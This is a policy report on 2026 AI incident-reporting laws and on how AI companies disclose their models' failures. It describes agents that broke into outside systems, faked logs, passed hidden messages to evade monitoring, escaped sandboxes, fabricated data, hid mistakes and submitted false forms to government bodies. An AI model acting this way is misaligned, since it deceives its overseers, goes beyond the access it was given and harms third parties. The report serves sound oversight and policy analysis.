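Leaks would matter less if companies had to report their failures to a government. California became the first US state to require this of frontier AI developers when its law SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in to them.

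### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report any "critical safety incident". According to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
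- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour

The threshold for a catastrophic risk, which the law's whistleblower rules also use, is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must materially contribute to the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

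The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether the developer was using the model internally.

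The public cannot see these reports, even through public-records requests. Developers and members of the public submit them confidentially through a portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. State legislators and the governor can receive the reports, possibly with trade secrets removed (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, Cal OES must also give legislators and the governor an annual summary with anonymised totals. The legislature's reason for secrecy was that publishing a report might endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. This makes sense for an unfixed security flaw, but not for an incident that ended a year ago.

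A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that amendments in 2025 cut this maximum from $10 million and limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

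### Applying the definition to the Hugging Face breach

| Reportable event | What the breach had | What it lacked, or what is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | Nothing publicly known | Access to weights; death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight; agents outside OpenAI's control | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
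| Loss of control | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| Deception of the developer | Secret messages and faked activity logs | Whether the test was designed to elicit this; whether it demonstrated a higher catastrophic risk |

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Snow was clearly right about every category that requires injury or enormous damage.

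Deception is more debatable. OpenAI was testing whether its agents could hack, not whether they would fake their own logs, so the exception for tests may not apply. Hundreds of agents evading their developer's monitoring to attack another company could also reasonably be seen as showing a higher risk of catastrophe. But the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and the damage was modest. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and its outside reviewers published their main reports, so the state may have reached its view without much of the evidence of deception.

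The contrary reading is reasonable, but a company could safely ignore it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* and related articles by LawAI, a legal research organisation, say that whether catastrophic risk has increased is a judgement "a developer cannot make with confidence". LawAI adds that public data does not show whether the internal model behind most of the attack was large enough to count as a frontier model.

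Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible. To be reportable under SB 1047, an incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but it did not have to hurt anyone. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it. Khanna still preferred federal regulation.

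### OpenAI's request and California's response

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and "compromise the third party's confidential information".

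This would cover the Hugging Face breach and the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal. The two early warnings would probably still go unreported, because anyone could edit the German wiki, and the internal service that agents took over in early July belonged to OpenAI, not to a third party.

Even this narrow change could be useful. When OpenAI made the request, its security team had known about the Medicare break-in for at least nine days, and Australia did not know. If SB 53's 15-day deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in to California by 27 August, two weeks before it told Australia.

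OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to ask California for more regulation. Smaller competitors may struggle to absorb the cost of stricter security, as Darren Kimura, a chief executive, pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In June, OpenAI had proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). If Congress had done this with SB 53's existing definition, California could not have widened it after the breach.

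California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September (CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). A subpoena can compel a company to hand over messages and logs that SB 53 would not require in a report, even if the incident qualified. Members of Congress also demanded key records from OpenAI but had received little by early September. A letter from a legislator is only a request unless a committee backs it with a subpoena.

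On 18 September, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). LawAI says he wanted a new definition of critical safety incidents that would cover a loss of control like the Hugging Face breach. The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

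SB 53's definition had not changed by early December. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that four lawmakers had drafted bills and that Newsom planned another order to help agencies prepare for them. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law.

### What the law has produced so far

The most detailed study of SB 53 in operation is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which 13 researchers wrote for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and published on 10 November. They warn that regulating too early may produce bad rules that are hard to remove, but that waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and on government bodies to check their claims.

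The researchers think that California's early choices, including which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency, will shape how it manages AI risks for years. They recommend making sure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and strengthening the organisations that test models. The researchers know the field well, but some have a stake in the subject. One has since joined Cal OES and another Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

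SB 53's weak point is verification. LawAI notes that the law does not let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report. Large developers must also send Cal OES regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, but a company can reduce what it has to send by assessing less. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

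LawAI wants companies to report events that anyone can recognise, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not harm follows. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet without permission. Under LawAI's definition and the current deadline, OpenAI would have had to report this by mid-June, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

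The team might not have recognised the event as reportable. LawAI also proposes requiring companies to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. The proposal would let Cal OES compel records and testimony, and let it warn other developers exposed to the same flaw.

Agents often do small things their developers did not intend, so under a wide definition a few officials could miss a serious report among hundreds of trivial ones. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Requiring only a short first report for minor events, with a fuller one on request, would address much of this concern.

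### Europe, New York and Illinois

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks "property" here probably means physical objects, which would exclude most hacking.

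The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, fill this gap by adding serious cybersecurity breaches. Neither is binding, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Act may also not cover a model that a company has never put on the European market, such as the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. However, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and OpenAI released it on 9 July.

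OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded the software repository RubyGems with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare break-in. LawAI thinks the legal uncertainty may partly explain why OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident. If so, the omission would be a mistake about the law and not concealment, though OpenAI chose the reading that required less of it. The German wiki would be another hard case, because the agents mostly used it as an open message board but also tried to tamper with it.

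| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Cal OES; police or another authority for imminent danger | Nothing on single incidents | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
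| EU AI Act | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches under the guidelines | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Nothing on single incidents | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. KPMG gives a single definition of a critical safety incident for all three state laws, so the New York and Illinois laws probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face breach either. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but it is counted only from when the company decides that an incident has occurred. Illinois's emergency management agency will administer SB 315, which differs most in requiring large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2028.

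AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three state laws, arguing that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling companies exactly how to build a safe model, but a weaker one for defining incidents narrowly, since a duty to report a break-in would not go out of date quickly.

### Whether the fines change the decision

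The next table adds a legal reporting duty to the earlier example. Disclosing the failure now costs the company $100 million, and being exposed after hiding it costs $400 million. The table assumes that the duty covers the failure and that anyone who exposes the failure also exposes the missing report.

| Illustrative legal duty | Hiding pays while the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
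| $1 million fine | 24.9% |
| $10 million fine, the earlier maximum in SB 53 | 24.4% |
| $1.5 billion fine, the EU maximum for a company with $50 billion in revenue | 5.3% |
| $1 million fine, but a confidential report costs only $20 million | 5.0% |

California's $1 million fine barely matters to a company of this size. Anthropic took in that much revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Even the $10 million fine that legislators first proposed would have changed little. The EU's maximum fine could change the decision, but regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

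A company has much less to lose by reporting a failure to the state if its customers won't find out, so confidential reporting may bring in failures that public reporting would not. But the company can then keep the same failure from the public, and outsiders can't check whether it reported. If Cal OES's first annual summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether there were none, whether none met the threshold or whether companies didn't report them.

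A legal duty to report also affects companies more than the size of the fine suggests. Company lawyers usually advise executives to obey the law even when the penalty is small, and breaking it can strengthen other lawsuits. A duty also gives safety employees a specific violation to report, and SB 53 protects them when they report it. These effects don't apply to failures outside the law's definition, which included nearly all the failures of 2026. For those, SB 53 barely changed the financial incentive to hide them.

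Detection of unreported incidents may improve before the fines do. An auditor in Illinois could compare a company's internal incident records with the reports it filed, which no outsider now does routinely. California has also passed laws to set up independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. But an auditor who sees only what the company selects would have the same problem as the evaluators who reviewed the Hugging Face breach.

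### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must hire auditors a month before the deadline for deciding what those auditors should check.

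Newsom, who was promoting his own state's rules at the time, criticized Washington's approach as "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". Trump has said he does not mind guardrails as long as they do not leave the United States far behind China. The Accord also has practical advantages, since it covers all six companies at once and should put auditors inside them a year before Illinois requires audits.

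The effect of auditing on concealment depends on whom the auditors can tell. If an auditor reports a hidden failure only to the chief executive, the only new person who knows is the auditor, who has a contract to protect. Requiring auditors to tell the board as well makes it harder to keep directors uninformed, as OpenAI's directors were about the GPT-4 test in India. Only a duty to tell a regulator would keep the government informed, as SB 53 was supposed to do. If the audit agreement is voluntary, the company can leave it when an audit becomes inconvenient.

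## Companies that publish their own models' failures

The law required little disclosure in 2026, so AI companies largely decided what the public would learn about their models' failures. OpenAI and Anthropic both published more than the law required. Both are public benefit corporations and tell customers and recruits that they exist to make advanced AI safe and beneficial. If that mission makes them more candid, the public has some protection that doesn't depend on leaks or laws. But publishing failures can also advertise the mission, in which case the failures a company publishes may not be representative of the rest.

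### OpenAI's misalignment reports

On 20 July 2026, a day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI described how an internal model had left its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to submit a finished piece of work. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that such models mostly seemed to escape to report that they had finished a task. He added that people may never find out if models also escape for other reasons.

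OpenAI adopted rules for reporting such behaviour later, and under pressure. On 5 September, the day after researchers described the agents on the German wiki, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly and promised a framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with its first six reports. Misalignment means, roughly, that a model acts against the values and safety goals its developer intended.

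*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) summarises the cases. An unreleased model added instructions to its own working notes, including some to ignore its developer's messages. Models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. Another model searched public code for leaked API keys (the passwords programs use to reach online services) and fabricated earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. In the other three cases, models uploaded files to public websites without asking or passed one another messages through an internal software store.

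All six incidents that OpenAI disclosed involved unreleased research models or training runs, as Constantin (2026) points out in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, and none came from a conversation with a customer.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then decide whether it is ready to publish, needs a minor investigation or needs a larger one. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving third parties, take longer. OpenAI may publish an initial notice early, but it can delay the details for security or legal reasons. Employees who think an incident should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, though this does little to prevent concealment if senior leaders want the incident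 kept quiet.

The slowest process therefore applies to many of the failures that outsiders have the strongest claim to know about. OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. The 12-business-day target probably would not have applied, because the case involved a third party. If it had, the period counted from that date would have ended on 28 August, almost four weeks before the Australian public heard of the break-in. OpenAI has good reason to be cautious in such cases, because an announcement could point attackers to a flaw the victim hasn't fixed. A deadline for warning the victim privately would avoid that problem, but Fried and Sabin don't describe one.

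The dates in the reports are also hard to interpret. OpenAI says it observed the behaviour in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. Both could be right if OpenAI noticed some of the behaviour months after it occurred, in which case OpenAI was unaware of it for part of the delay.

### Anthropic's published failures

Anthropic has published unflattering results for longer and in more detail. It issues a system card with each model and a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In the system card for Mythos Preview, it reported that the model had broken out of a sandbox during a test, emailed a researcher and posted details of its actions online. Testers had told the model to try to escape, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos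 model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026).

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives a rough measure of how much the companies publish. METR searched public documents for cases of agents misbehaving, mostly in real use, and found 24 with enough detail to include. Anthropic's system cards provided 21, an OpenAI blog post provided three, and none came from Google or Meta. The count is weak evidence of whose agents misbehave most, since a company that published nothing would have no incidents in it.

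Anthropic also publishes accounts of ordinary engineering mistakes. In September 2025 it explained that three infrastructure bugs had made Claude's answers worse for some users since August. Users had already been complaining, but they couldn't have identified the bugs themselves. Anthropic's threat reports cover criminal misuse of Claude. The latest, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), includes cases of fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. These reports are less awkward for the company because they describe other people's wrongdoing, which Anthropic caught.

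Anthropic's most important admission followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 23 July 2026 it began checking whether its models had reached the internet during hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. It notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

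In each test, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in a test environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the internet open. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database and carried on after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. A third, unreleased model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

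Anthropic disclosed the break-ins six days after discovering them, although they went back to April. It had said nothing earlier because it didn't know about them. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it had managed to reach had noticed anything before the review. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for some time, which makes this one of the best examples of voluntary disclosure by an AI company.

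Anthropic's first account was incomplete. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, the company found some that its earlier search had missed, and these showed a fourth break-in, from January 2026. It disclosed the break-in on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious. METR's involvement helped uncover the fourth break-in before METR had published anything.

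Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure and listed ways they differed from OpenAI's. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had added two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The July post had described the behaviour in detail, so Anthropic did not hide the evidence of these problems.

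### The visa applications

Anthropic was less forthcoming on 9 October, when it disclosed further cases, including one in which Claude had submitted "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have". It said the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported the same day that an Anthropic model had sent the US State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Another false submission, a tip about an unsolved murder, went to the Philadelphia police.

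Anthropic said it left out the organisations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds, although a public visa form is already visible to anyone. The delay is harder to defend, because Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September but did not tell the State Department until 8 October. On 6 October, it assured an Australian parliamentary committee that it had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems. This may well have been true, but Anthropic already knew about the American cases.

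The White House responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". It called disclosure compulsory but, as Curi and colleagues noted, did not say how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

### Four companies and one testing firm

Irregular's mistake affected four AI companies, which allows an unusually direct comparison between them. Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

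| Company | What its models broke into during Irregular's tests | Became public | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four organisations | 30 July; the fourth on 9 September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | A real website | By 5 August | OpenAI |
| Meta | Another company's service | 5 August | The Information |
| Google | Three companies | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |

Meta, which doesn't market itself on safety, confirmed its incident only after The Information reported it. Meta had known about the incident for little more than a week, so it may have been planning to disclose it anyway. CTV News quotes Meta blaming a misconfiguration by Irregular, whereas Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Meta also promised a full retrospective (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*).

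Google had longer to disclose its model's break-ins, but kept quiet for about seven weeks. It said it hadn't thought they warranted disclosure because the model did no harm and stopped after identifying its targets as real (quoted in Willison, 2026). One of Anthropic's models had also stopped at that point, and Anthropic included the case in its July report. Although Google withheld the failure from the public, it did eventually tell the affected companies.

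The comparison favours the companies with a mission, but it covers only four companies, and they differ in other ways. Google DeepMind also says it wants AI to benefit humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic were under closer scrutiny after the Hugging Face break-in, which also made disclosure less damaging for Anthropic, since a competitor had just admitted something worse. The comparison does suggest that being publicly listed doesn't guarantee candour, since Meta and Google were listed at the time and OpenAI and Anthropic were not.

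The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to sell, reported on 4 August that agents it was testing had tried to attack real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. It published within a week of the last attempt, and Anthropic was about as fast.

### How a mission affects the incentive

A mission can attract employees who expect openness and object when they don't get it. It also leads a company to make promises that outsiders can check. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of omitting Astra's risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework describing them. A company that has preached safety also looks worse when someone exposes a cover-up.

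But disclosing failures can also hurt such a company more. If customers choose Anthropic because they think it is careful, evidence of carelessness damages one of its main assets. Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had called too dangerous to release publicly, and techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* called this "a rough look" for a company that had built its brand on safety.

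In the earlier example, a company lost 10 if it disclosed a failure and 40 if a hidden failure was exposed, so hiding had the lower expected loss when the chance of exposure was below 25%. Suppose a safety brand adds x to the loss from disclosure and y to the loss from exposure. The threshold becomes (10 + x)/(40 + y), which is below 25% only if y is more than four times x. If x is 5 and y is 40, the threshold falls to about 19%, and the brand gives the company more reason to disclose failures. If x is 15 and y is still 40, the threshold rises to about 31%, and the company has more reason to hide them.

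Leaders may also come to believe that protecting the company protects the world. An executive who thinks a less careful competitor would otherwise build the most powerful AI can feel a duty to stay silent about a failure. This argument would have some merit if the belief were correct, but it would excuse almost any concealment. The person making it also usually owns shares in the company, and so may benefit financially from the silence. No published message shows an executive of either company hiding a failure for this reason.

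Publishing some failures can also make it easier for a company to keep quiet about others, because readers who have seen it disclose frightening behaviour may assume that it discloses everything.

### Testing for selective candour

Some failures are better publicity than others. A model that escapes from a sandbox is alarming but also looks clever, while a misconfigured server or a deleted customer database just looks incompetent. Suppose that a company loses 10 if it discloses either kind of failure and 40 if it hides the failure and is exposed, but that disclosing the escape also brings attention worth 6. The net loss from disclosing the escape is then 4, so hiding it loses less on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10%. At a 15% chance, a company that cared only about money would publish the escape and hide the deleted database.

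If disclosure is partly promotion, companies can be expected to volunteer alarming model behaviour more readily than security lapses, broken procedures or harm to users. The table sorts the main cases of 2026 at OpenAI and Anthropic. It separates alarming behaviour that stayed inside the company from behaviour that reached other people's systems, because outsiders can discover only the second kind without the company's help.

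| Kind of failure | The company spoke first | Somebody else spoke first |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming behaviour inside the company | Anthropic: Mythos Preview's escape (April). OpenAI: an internal model's escape (20 July); six misalignment reports (16 September) | Both: models that hid their reasoning, in outline only |
| Alarming behaviour that reached outsiders | Anthropic: break-ins during tests (30 July); false submissions to government bodies (9 October, the same day as press reports). OpenAI: a break-in during Irregular's tests (by 5 August) | OpenAI: Hugging Face (16 July); the German wiki (4 September); RubyGems (mid-September); Medicare (23 September); Wikimedia's sites (early October) |
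| Security lapses, broken procedures and harm to users | Anthropic: an open path to models without biological filters (in a risk report) | Anthropic: unauthorised use of Mythos Preview (April); Cathedral's intrusion (October). OpenAI: users' deleted files (July); ChatGPT's replies to the Tumbler Ridge attacker (24 September) |

The companies were the first to disclose the failure in three of the four cases in the top row and one of the five in the bottom row, which seems to fit the prediction. But hardly anyone else could have revealed the cases in the top row, so that row would look the same if OpenAI and Anthropic had hidden nine internal escapes for every one they published.

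The other two rows are a fairer comparison, since outsiders had some evidence in most of those cases. The companies spoke first in three of eight cases of alarming behaviour and one of five lapses or harms. One more voluntary disclosure among the lapses or harms would erase the difference. A company that speaks second isn't always hiding something. OpenAI probably didn't know that its agents were responsible when Hugging Face announced the break-in.

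Several cases count against the idea that alarming behaviour is good publicity. OpenAI's agents on the German wiki were ingenious, yet OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, as Nolan (2026) noted in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. Google did not boast that Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic played down the alarming interpretation of its own break-ins in July, whereas a company seeking publicity of that kind would have emphasised it.

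Both companies have also volunteered failures that were unlikely to impress anyone. Anthropic's open access path is the clearest example, because outsiders were unlikely to learn of it and it showed only that the company had made a mistake. In its August report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that agents had read 956 secrets stored in its own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. It also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for using unintended methods (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's disclosures are weaker evidence of candour, because the break-in was already public and state attorneys general were asking the company to preserve documents.

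Harm to users is harder to classify than the table suggests. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that OpenAI had warned of such risks before users lost their files. OpenAI has also published research in which AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for misbehaviour that might explain why a user's mood got worse. Both examples suggest that OpenAI is not trying to discuss only its unreleased models.

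OpenAI has been quick to publish misbehaviour that stayed inside the company and slower to publish misbehaviour that affected someone else. When it released the six reports on 16 September, it left out the Medicare break-in, which it had known about for at least five weeks. The omission may have been selective, but OpenAI may also have been trying not to help other intruders, because the Australian agency had confirmed the flaw in its portal only the day before. Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because it voluntarily disclosed its July break-ins even though the victims were real organisations.

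The embedded evaluators could run a much better test. Suppose a company's internal records for a year list 40 cases of alarming model behaviour and 40 comparable security lapses, and the company has published 20 of the behaviour cases and 4 of the lapses. An evaluator who could read those records and had permission to publish the four numbers could show that the company was selective without revealing any incident. Similar publication rates would suggest that it was not. The evaluator would also have to check why the company withheld each case, since some security lapses are dangerous to describe until they are fixed.
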